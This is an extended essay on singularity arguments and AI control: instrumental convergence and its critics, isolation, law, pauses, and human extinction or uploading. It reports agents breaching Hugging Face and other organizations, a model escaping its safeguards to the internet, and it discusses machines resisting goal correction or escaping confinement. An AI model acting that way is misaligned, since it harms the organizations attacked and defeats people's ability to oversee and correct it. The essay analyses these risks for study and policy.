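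Gallow and Thorstad both object that Bostrom conflates two claims: that survival, resources and so on *would help* with a wide range of goals, and that intelligent agents are *likely to pursue* them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to take over the world first, because that would delay the milk.

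Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with so few drawbacks that doing so would almost always be worthwhile. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires, which we shouldn't do if we accept the orthogonality thesis. This answer doesn't cover every drawback, because a more capable machine is less likely to fail in the attempt, whatever it wants.

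Thorstad adds that even the second claim is too weak, because catastrophe requires machines to pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, and hardly anyone seriously wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without wiping out all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people elsewhere. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because states also hold back when their competitors can retaliate, whereas a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would have only its own values to restrain it.

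#### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests the convergence thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns each way the world could turn out, W, a random number, D(W), for how much Sia would like it. No outcome is expected to be better than any other, the numbers are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest.

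If Sia makes a single choice and we compare any two of her options, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. Random desires therefore do not favour seizing resources over calculating more digits of π. With three or more options, she is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Sia judges an option A by its expected value, the sum of D(W) × P(W) over all outcomes, where D(W) is how strongly she desires outcome W and P(W) is its probability if she chooses A. If the desires are random numbers that follow a bell curve, our uncertainty about this value is proportional to √(ΣP(W)²). The square root is 1 for an option with one certain outcome and 0.5 for an option with four equally likely outcomes, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. An option that leaves less to chance therefore has a more uncertain value, which makes it more often the best of the three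 and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's chances of picking each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow also finds that Sia is biased toward keeping her current desires, as Bostrom thought, and toward options that give her more choices later. He finds no bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement as such. Protecting the life of a highly disruptive agent might leave more to chance than ending it. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

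Disempowering humanity doesn't have to be the default outcome to be worth worrying about. Gallow also proves that if Sia has n options, she will choose any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If she has four options and one would disempower humanity, the chance that she chooses it is at least 12.5%, which would be appalling even though nothing in her rationality especially favours that option. Real decisions involve many more options, which makes the guaranteed minimum tiny. The result also assumes that Sia's desires are random. Gallow grants this to Bostrom for the sake of argument, but no company is trying to produce random desires.

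The bias toward keeping one's desires is important for control, because a machine that protects its goals will resist people who try to correct them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require a machine to keep its goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so abandoning it does not count as failing to take the means to a goal the agent has. A critic replied in a discussion of the LessWrong post announcing the paper that people will probably build machines that judge the future by their own present values anyway, because humans are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that are not. The dispute also affects Chalmers's hopes. If machines do not hold on to their goals, people can correct bad values more easily, but good values are less likely to last for 49 generations.

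#### Counting the ways to want things

The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues tried to prove a form of instrumental convergence in 2021. In a small example, a robot can shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and then settle in any one of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the robot does better by staying on. The theorems generalize this to any set of rewards. Across all the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, options that keep more possibilities open do better at least as often as they do worse. Turner and his colleagues conjectured that agents that maximize their reward would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

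One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorems are about keeping options open, which a robot might do to help people or save the whales. A robot that keeps its options open therefore need not want to disempower anyone.

He also shows that the same reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many connected states, which the robot can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and three other states remain, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of 13. By this way of counting, most robots would choose to count sheep forever, and the danger would be easy to solve. A defender could say that a clever robot would see that the ten states are practically the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the robot will do, which undermines the original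 argument about shutdown.

Finally, Thorstad argues that we learn little about the values an agent is likely to have by rearranging its current ones. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would become a robber, but he was never likely to become one. If we added blackmail and murder, most rearrangements would favour crime, yet he would be no more likely to commit any of these crimes. Training does not shuffle a machine's values at random either.

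This last objection is the most serious, because the theorems can predict behaviour only if counting is somehow linked to likelihood. In a forum comment, Elstner accepts that Turner's results do not show that a particular agent will probably seek power, but suggests that later work by Victoria Krakovna supports that conclusion more directly, because it extends the theorems toward trained agents. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner conceded that one of his early results was "a bit tautological", though he still thought the conceptual argument was strong. The objection about the whales is weaker when the question is control, because a robot that resists shutdown for the sake of the whales is no easier to stop than one that resists for worse reasons.

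#### What training might produce

If counting possible aims does not tell us which ones machines will have, we have to look at how people make the machines. Training sometimes produces the wrong aim. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's top, and it turned the block on its end instead of stacking it.

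Thorstad thinks these failures fall far short of sacrificing humanity, and that many of them depend on very simple systems. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The example shows that machines no longer have to take instructions as literally as Russell's machine does, but it is much weaker evidence of what a machine will do several hours into a difficult task, when a forbidden step would help. Thorstad himself says that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us.

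### Isolation and law

If people cannot be sure of a machine's aims, they might keep it where it can do no harm. Chalmers considers an ideal version of this, the "leakproof singularity", in which AI systems exist in a simulated world and nothing that happens there can affect ours. He concludes that it is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system is useful or interesting to us only if it affects us. Even observing it lets information out, which may change what we do. If it discovers a cure for a disease, people have to act on the discovery to benefit. He also thinks that nobody could confine a superintelligence for long if it wanted to leave.

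Chalmers still recommends isolation for early systems, because it would give people time to study them before granting more access. Isolation can help people find out whether a machine's aims are safe, but it can't make up for unsafe aims. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would never release an isolated machine, even with good reason to think it benign. Chalmers is not sure he agrees, because somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

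Hanson has argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values. By Chalmers's account, Hanson's proposal likens conflict between people and machines to conflict between generations. The old want to keep their position and the young want to take it, and societies manage this with familiar arrangements, such as contracts under which older people pay younger ones to remain loyal in certain ways.

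Chalmers answers that the young are not enormously more powerful than the old. People may have too little to offer superintelligent machines to keep them loyal, and the machines may have little reason to respect human courts. The history of indigenous peoples and their invaders does not suggest that a stronger society will obey a weaker one's laws. Machines might make their own laws, but those might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

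Hanson's idea looks more plausible if there are many machines of similar power that need contracts and property to deal with one another. They might then hesitate to rob people, in case doing so weakened rules they all relied on. But human societies have often upheld property rights among their own members while taking land from outsiders. Chalmers seems right to conclude that law will help only if the machines' values and motives fall within a suitable range. Law could still help a good deal with machines that are only somewhat more capable than we are.

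### Loss of control in 2026

In 2026 people lost control of AI agents that were far from superintelligent. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the breach, found that about 700 agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

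These cases show that an agent can do things nobody authorized without being superintelligent or wanting to rule anyone. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The attack is a small example of instrumental convergence, since agents with a narrow task took a harmful step because it seemed useful. It is also a reason not to rely on what a model says in conversation to predict how it will act. Hundreds of agents broke into a company's computers, even though the kind of language model they were built on can easily explain why one should not.

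But these incidents don't show that control must fail once machines are superintelligent. Nothing METR reported suggests that the agents were seeking power for its own sake, and Thorstad could fairly say that their behaviour was far from pursuing power to a catastrophic degree. Some of the failures came from human mistakes that people can correct. OpenAI contained its agents and later paused some of its training, so people lost control of particular systems only temporarily. More capable machines might understand better what people want, but they might also be better at getting round restrictions, and we can't determine from a few incidents with weaker systems which effect will be stronger.

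The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. That delay is more worrying than the agents' motives. With the agents of 2026, people could still step in a week late. If machines were improving as quickly as an intelligence explosion requires, a system might already have several successors by the time people identified it.

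## Whether people could stop or slow the process

If people had already stopped or slowed the process that produces runaway systems, they would not have to identify one in time. Anyone who says that machines will eventually escape control assumes that nobody will stop or slow the process, or that nobody can. Chalmers assumes neither and concludes only that superintelligence will come unless defeaters prevent it. He was inclined to think that defeaters were a more serious obstacle to a singularity than diminishing returns or a weak link between abilities.

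### Circumstances and motives

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones (unfavourable circumstances) and motivational ones (lack of motivation). The division follows from a simple view of action, that someone who is able to do a thing, wants to do it enough, and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Either kind of defeater could arise before human-level AI, between human-level AI and AI+, or between AI+ and superintelligence.

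Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages. Chalmers could not exclude a global war or a nanotechnological accident that ended technological progress, and he noted that AI itself might cause such a disaster. He was less worried about shortages. Most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and thought AI+ would probably find ways to exploit more.

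The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if a singularity is likely, then superintelligent beings have probably simulated us and will probably destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards. A simulation that nobody is watching poses little danger to its makers, so they would have little reason to end it.

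Motivational defeaters include unwillingness and active prevention, in which some people use legal, financial or military means to stop others. Machines might also be unwilling, either because their designers made them so or because an AI+ realized that a more intelligent successor was not in its interests. Like us, it might not be sure it could control a machine more intelligent than itself.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but he gave no separate argument for ranking them first. He seems to have ranked them partly by elimination, since shortages seemed unlikely and he could say little about disasters except that they might happen. He also thought that most people might turn against building AI as the singularity drew closer. Even so, he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeater.

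Chalmers's argument could not settle whether people will stop or slow the process, since we cannot predict from facts about algorithms whether a parliament will ban them. A believer in the singularity might answer that a single AI+ would be enough if it badly wants to create greater AI+. Chalmers accepts that this may be true if that system is the first AI+. If others exist before it, they may be able to control it and prevent it from creating greater AI+.

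### The argument from competition

Vinge thought that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

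Vinge's account also makes it hard to say what a ban should cover. He thought most people improving computer networks, or the links between people and computers, did not recognize that their work might lead to superhuman intelligence. A government could outlaw a giant training run much more easily than every improvement in office software.

Chalmers heard a similar argument when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Someone asked whether the military or another branch of government might prevent the creation of AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. The government would see an American AI+ as risky, but a Chinese one, for example, as far riskier. Chalmers thought one might therefore expect an arms race.

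The West Point discussion is good evidence of how people in a military academy reason, and governments may well reason in the same way. But it does not follow from each party's having a reason to continue that nobody can stop. Suppose that two rivals each choose whether to pause, and that the outcomes are worth these invented scores to the first of them:

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
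|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **You continue** | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, you score one point more by continuing than by pausing. The rival faces the same scores, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is the situation Vinge describes.

Now suppose that the two sign an agreement under which anyone caught continuing loses 2 points. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, the penalty for continuing averages 2*p* points. Without the penalty, continuing gains a side 1 point in either column, so both sides do better by pausing whenever *p* is above one half. Neither has to trust the other or be certain that inspections will work, but they need inspectors who succeed often enough and someone able to impose the penalty, which is harder between countries than between companies under one government.

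The score of 4 for continuing alone depends on the winner being able to use what it has built. Vinge denied this when he wrote that a superhuman machine would not be humanity's tool. If both rivals agreed with him, continuing alone might be worth only 2. Each would then prefer to pause as long as the other paused, and inspectors could maintain the pause without any penalty by reassuring each rival that the other was complying. People therefore have less reason to race for a superintelligence the more firmly they believe that nobody could control it.

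This may not be enough to stop a race. The earlier advances bring real advantages, and nobody knows which machine will be the last that people can control. A government that is very confident in its engineers will still see a 4 in the table, and its rivals may then decide they have to continue too.

Governments can also change what companies gain by continuing. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since technologies develop in whatever direction makes money and regulation affects which direction that is. Companies that complain about competitive pressure also create some of it. Anthropic says that it competes at the frontier partly to set a safety standard for others to copy. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence for this purpose, Anthropic also induces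 other companies to do the same.

### Ways to slow an explosion

People probably can't stop the explosion completely, but they might be able to slow it. Chalmers suggested a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems. People would study these machines before deciding whether to build the next generation, which would have the same aversion from the start. He called the method very far from foolproof and thought competition might lead builders to ignore such constraints.

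Making machines averse to creating successors depends on designers being able to instil the right values, which is one of the things people would be trying to check. By 2026 it had also become harder to specify what the machines should be averse to, because an AI agent that writes one piece of training code under supervision has not created a successor, but thousands of such pieces may add up to one.

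A waiting period imposed from outside avoids this difficulty. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei also proposed a law requiring a longer wait, of roughly 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* adds that safety work could continue during the 14 days and that a regulator could greatly extend the legally required wait. It also reports that Amodei compared the 14-day rule to the control rods of a nuclear reactor.

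If each generation of models takes six months to produce, a 14-day wait makes the cycle only about 8% longer. The wait would matter much more in an explosion, because however fast the machines could design their successors, there could be at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The rule would limit growth in the same way as the month that a new chip spends in the factory. Growth could still be fast, since four generations that each improve by 50% make a fivefold gain in a year. Older models could also keep doing research while the newest one waited, and a company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that were each too small to count.

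The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed enforcing the delay with an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would monitor the world for attempts to build other AI+ and prevent them until people better understood the process and its risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny must be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time somebody had built a nanny at one level of intelligence, an ordinary system at the next level would exist and make it obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this problem, but he doubted that countries could organize one, and a single breakaway group could leave everyone worse off than if nobody had tried.

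The objection is strong if the nanny has to outwit the systems it polices, but weaker if the nanny starts with control of the world's data centres, since a slightly more intelligent rival could do little against it without computers to run on. In that case, though, people would have given one superhuman machine power over all the others, and they would need to be very sure of its aims. The plan would therefore give people time to learn how to control such machines only if they could already control one.

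On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for a flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, instead of a limit on how fast AI advances. According to UA.News, companies would have to prove that they had reliable safeguards for each level before moving up to it, and the first test would be whether people could see and understand what a model was doing. In Chalmers's terms, this would be a motivational defeater, because people could build more intelligent systems but would choose not to.

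However, a ceiling requires a way to measure models, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes comparisons difficult. Even with a common method, a model might stay under the ceiling and still become much better at something dangerous, because prediction error is a poor guide to ability.

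### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI briefly stopped some of its training in August 2026, although Vinge's argument implies that a company in a close race will not stop. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, though it reports in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the run on 28 August. In September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. OpenAI said that this pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard.

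These pauses show that competition does not always outweigh caution. They are weaker evidence that caution can outweigh competition for long, since OpenAI stopped to repair its safeguards and intended to continue afterwards.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on safety can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

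His plan began with outside evaluators, like those Anthropic plans to admit, who would work inside each company and check whether it was keeping its promises. In the example of the two rivals, they would raise *p*, the chance of catching a cheat. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.

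Elon Musk also endorsed the appeal, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by outsiders but would not slow an intelligence explosion, because a company could still use its unreleased models to build better ones.

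More than 1,300 employees, from every American company at the frontier, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to ask the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, interpret the letter as a call for the *option* to slow down. They support preparing that option now, through policies that would do little harm if the fears turned out to be exaggerated. The signatures therefore show that many people at these companies want someone to be able to slow the research, but not that all 1,300 would stop work now.

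The governments were much less willing. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", which is close to what Chalmers heard at West Point. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. It had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. China has little reason to join a pause designed to keep it behind the United States.

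Some agreements were still reached. In late September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two countries agreed to hold talks, and the American side announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it adds some checking but no penalty. Neither agreement limits what anyone may train. They would help a future slowdown mainly by giving the parties somewhere to negotiate one.

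On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own and postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continued, which would make up for part of the delay. It also reports that Amodei said he would extend the postponement if he was not satisfied with security by January. Even if all progress at Anthropic had stopped for those six weeks, the company would have lost about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the recent rate of 14 points a year.

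The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 16% on the day of the announcement. Reed Albergotti, a Semafor editor quoted by UA.News, thinks slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, the commercial reason to continue is weaker than it looks. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down, disagreed with the calls to do so.

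Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause, because competitors who agree to slow down together may violate it. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei concluded that only legislation could ensure wide compliance, and legislators could also remove the antitrust obstacle.

Lawmakers might go further than Amodei wants. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also argues that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and he rejects the comparison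 to rolling dice with fixed odds. Whether a pause is feasible also depends on what many of these people choose.

### How long a stop would have to last

By early December 2026, no government had stopped the development of more capable AI, and the pauses had lasted weeks. Chalmers's argument allows centuries, so a delay of six weeks, or even of Amodei's year or two, does not affect his conclusion. Such a delay could still greatly improve people's chances of keeping control if they use the time to learn how to test and correct the machines. To prevent the outcome Chalmers predicts, a ban would have to bind everyone who can build superintelligence, now or later, for as long as the means exist.

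The claim that a worldwide ban would eventually fail holds only if the yearly risk of breakdown doesn't shrink quickly enough. Suppose the risk stays at 1% a year. The ban then has a 37% chance of lasting one century and a 13% chance of lasting two, and given enough time it is almost certain to fail. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, as inspectors gain experience and countries get used to the rules, the ban has about an 82% chance of lasting forever.

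Better algorithms would make a ban harder to enforce. A frontier training run currently takes so many specialized chips that inspectors could look for them. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years, and many more groups could afford it. A lasting ban would therefore have to cover research on algorithms as well as large data centres. Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could watch for such research there, but not in a laboratory they didn't know about.

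## What an end of the human era would mean

Many writers expect the human era to end if no ban lasts and machines far surpass people. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." That could mean that everyone on Earth dies, or that people go on living much as they do now but are no longer the cleverest beings around.

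### Vinge's dates and routes

Vinge predicted that the means to build a superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. He also expected the intelligence itself to arrive between 2005 and 2030. In late 2026 that window still had more than three years left, and experts disagreed about whether AI had reached even the human level. The thirty-year prediction is harder to judge, because the means could exist before anyone uses them. If somebody builds such a machine in 2029 with chips and methods that already existed in 2023, the thirty-year prediction will have been right.

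Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. He also mentions the view that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, which might put the computers of the time ten orders of magnitude behind the brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of such complicated machines, and nothing would ever "wake up". Chip makers kept fitting more transistors onto their best chips for at least another twenty years. This supports Vinge only modestly, because he expected the software to be the tricky part.

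Only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, computers that become superhuman by themselves, leaves people out. Two others enhance people, and in the fourth, large networks and their users might together become superhumanly intelligent. Vinge thought building on human intelligence would probably be much easier than creating AI, but by 2026 most of the dramatic progress had come from computers.

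He had also hoped that enhancing people would be clearly safer, but admitted that he could not show this. Enhanced individuals might form a "rather sinister elite". Millions of years of deadly competition have also shaped human nature, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

### Four ways for an era to end

The end of the human era could mean any of these:

- People are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth.
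- People no longer decide what happens.
- People die out.
- People change into something else.

If superintelligence arrived, humans would by definition no longer be the most intelligent. AI+ would be enough for this, whatever the machines wanted or could do in the world. The loss may change less than it seems to, since people still enjoy chess decades after computers became better at it.

For people to stop deciding what happens, the machines must also have power and aims of their own, and people must be unable to correct or stop them. The argument for loss of control adds these premises. People might also gradually hand over their decisions to machines that have no aims of their own.

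For a loss of control to cause human extinction, the machines would also have to set out to eliminate people, take what people need to live, or change the world without regard for whether people could survive in it. Vinge thought extinction was possible but not necessarily the most frightening outcome. Superhuman minds might still use minds of roughly human ability as components of larger systems, and some of those minds might have a single-minded dedication that we would now treat as madness. People could also die out while still in control of their machines, for example in a war fought with perfectly obedient weapons.

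The human era could end without any hostile machine if people changed into something else. This would require a technology for altering or replacing brains, enough people who choose to use it, and some reason to say the result is no longer human. Vinge considered this the best outcome anyone could ask for, because humans would then be their own successors.

Forecasts often mix these outcomes. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* describes one in which humans go extinct through some combination of voluntarily becoming machines and losing an evolutionary competition with them, while a few survivors live in something like a zoo. Calling all of this "extinction" hides the difference between people who choose to become machines, and may see the change as an improvement, and people who starve because machines have taken the farmland.

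### Whether anyone can see past the singularity

Vinge thought the singularity would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He could describe what would happen a month or two later only by analogy, mainly with the rise of humankind among the animals.

If, taken strictly, none of our models will apply to the new era, nobody can confidently predict anything about it, including whether the machines will kill us or look after us. Vinge did not take the claim that strictly. He said the new era could be "pretty bad", and he predicted that its minds would copy and merge parts of themselves. He also compared people to someone who sets off an avalanche, and thought that our choices beforehand could make the outcome less hostile. If he was right about that, we must already know something that lets us predict at least a little of what comes afterwards.

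More plausibly, people could predict some results without predicting the steps. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster cannot predict her moves but can predict that she will win. However, this depends on knowing what she wants. If she wants the beginner to win, the prediction will be wrong, and her skill makes that error more likely. Forecasts of both doom and safety therefore need evidence about the machines' aims.

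One argument for doom is meant to work without that evidence. *Losing the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that the main reason to expect any specific feature of life or minds in the distant future is that something wants it to be there. Usefulness alone will not preserve human ways of doing things, because evolution rarely found the best possible design. Neurons, for instance, are not the fastest possible computers. It concludes that if we know nothing about what the machines will want, we should expect a future without people, because people need very particular conditions to exist.

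This is a serious argument, but it has the same weakness as Turner's counting of possible rewards, because it treats the machines' aims as if they were drawn at random. Developers may fail to give AI the aims they intend, but their failures are unlikely to be spread evenly across all possible aims.

Forecasts of what superintelligent minds would think may also reveal more about the forecaster's own views than about superintelligence. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan suggested that very advanced minds would move past our philosophical puzzles. Chalmers noticed that these minds seemed to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan found most attractive. Chalmers, a dualist, joked that by the same reasoning superintelligent systems "will certainly be dualists".

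A person who cannot rule out extinction still has a strong reason to slow down or take precautions, just as passengers can want their plane inspected without believing it will crash. But being unable to rule out extinction does not show that it is likely.

### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers asked what place people could have in a world with AI+ or superintelligence, and found four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He considered extinction obviously bad from our standpoint.

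In isolation, people and machines would have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. Chalmers expected many people to dislike this because it would shut them off from progress elsewhere, like a country that refuses all foreign ideas. Others might be content with it. The more serious problem is that isolation is possible only if the machines' aims allow them to leave people alone with enough land and energy.

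Chalmers feared that human lives would seem much less significant if people shared a world with machines as their inferiors. He also thought this might not work, because the machines would operate so much faster than people. He found the arrangement more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he still preferred to be their equal.

Neither of his objections seems decisive. Most people know that they will never match Einstein, and they still find meaning in families, friendships and work that somebody else could do better. A difference in speed also doesn't prevent machines from serving people. Vinge imagined a servant that was a thousand times as capable as its master and could grant every safe wish while keeping 99.9% of its time free.

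If machines became our superiors, our position would be insecure because it would depend on their goodwill. According to Vinge, Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. In an intelligence explosion, every generation of machines except the last would soon have a superior. The rule might therefore give machines a selfish reason to be kind to us, but only if their successors cared how they had treated people. Vinge admitted that the payoff was hard to spell out and that most of his friends did not believe in the rule.

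That left integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. Chalmers expected that people would eventually have to give up their biological brains altogether to keep up with the machines. This would give people a future as equals, but the machines' aims would still matter. If AI+ arrives before anyone can enhance a human brain that far, people will reach integration only if the machines help them or at least do not stop them.

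### Whether an uploaded person survives

Integration probably requires *uploading*, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. In one form of destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, and load a record of its neurons and connections into a simulation. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would learn to imitate individual neurons and then replace them, until none of the original brain was left.

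Chalmers thinks the upload would probably be conscious. If consciousness disappeared during a gradual transfer, it would have to either vanish when a single tiny part was replaced or fade while the person kept behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed. He finds both hard to believe. Philosophers who think only living tissue can be conscious would disagree.

Even a conscious upload might be a different person. Suppose technicians copy Dave into a computer and leave his brain unharmed. The man who walks out of the laboratory seems to be Dave, and the upload seems to be a copy. It is hard to see why destroying his brain would have made the copy Dave. But suppose instead that they replace 1% of his brain with a digital equivalent each month for a hundred months. It is hard to say in which month Dave died, so he seems to have survived. If he can survive a transfer that takes years,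 he can presumably survive one that takes hours or minutes, and then perhaps an instantaneous one.

The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about destructive uploading. Chalmers leaned towards thinking that a person would survive it, but said he would hesitate before trying it. He considered gradual uploading the safest kind and would happily choose it over an increasingly slow biological life. In a 2009 survey, 931 philosophers answered a similar question about a teletransporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, while 31% thought the person would die.

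Someone sure that instant destruction is death can also reverse the second argument and conclude that gradual uploading is just a slower death. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject the common preference for the gradual method. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends that preference against them, arguing that a person can rationally expect to survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying.

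The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone would survive either method. They argued that if a brain in Australia were destroyed and its upload started in the United States, the person would have moved without passing through the places in between, which objects do not do. Chalmers answered that a university can move to another town as soon as somebody issues a decree. That reply is weaker than it looks, because a university exists partly by agreement, and the two sides dispute whether a person is anything like that.

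They thought that a gradual upload would involve the same jump when the computer assembled its data. Chalmers has the stronger argument here, because in the process he describes, the artificial neurons work with the remaining natural ones from the start, so no new system suddenly appears.

Surviving the transfer would not be enough for integration, because an exact upload would be no more intelligent than the original brain and would then have to change enormously. Vinge thought that a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, after enough growth, with the person it had once been.

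### Bad for us, or bad from any point of view

People who fear the end of the human era may be asking how good the future will be for them and those they care about, or how good it will be from a neutral standpoint. Chalmers separates these questions because they can have different answers. Replacing every human with nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad for us, but he thinks there is a case that it would be good from a neutral standpoint, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

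The case is much weaker if value depends on consciousness or happiness. Chalmers's argument that uploads are conscious applies to systems organized like a brain, but does not show that a superintelligence with a different design would feel anything. *Losing the Future* suggests that people who could choose the long-term future would presumably include consciousness, happiness and care for others in it. By that argument, machines would preserve these things only if their goals included them. A civilization of highly intelligent machines that felt nothing might therefore be bad for us and worth little from any standpoint.

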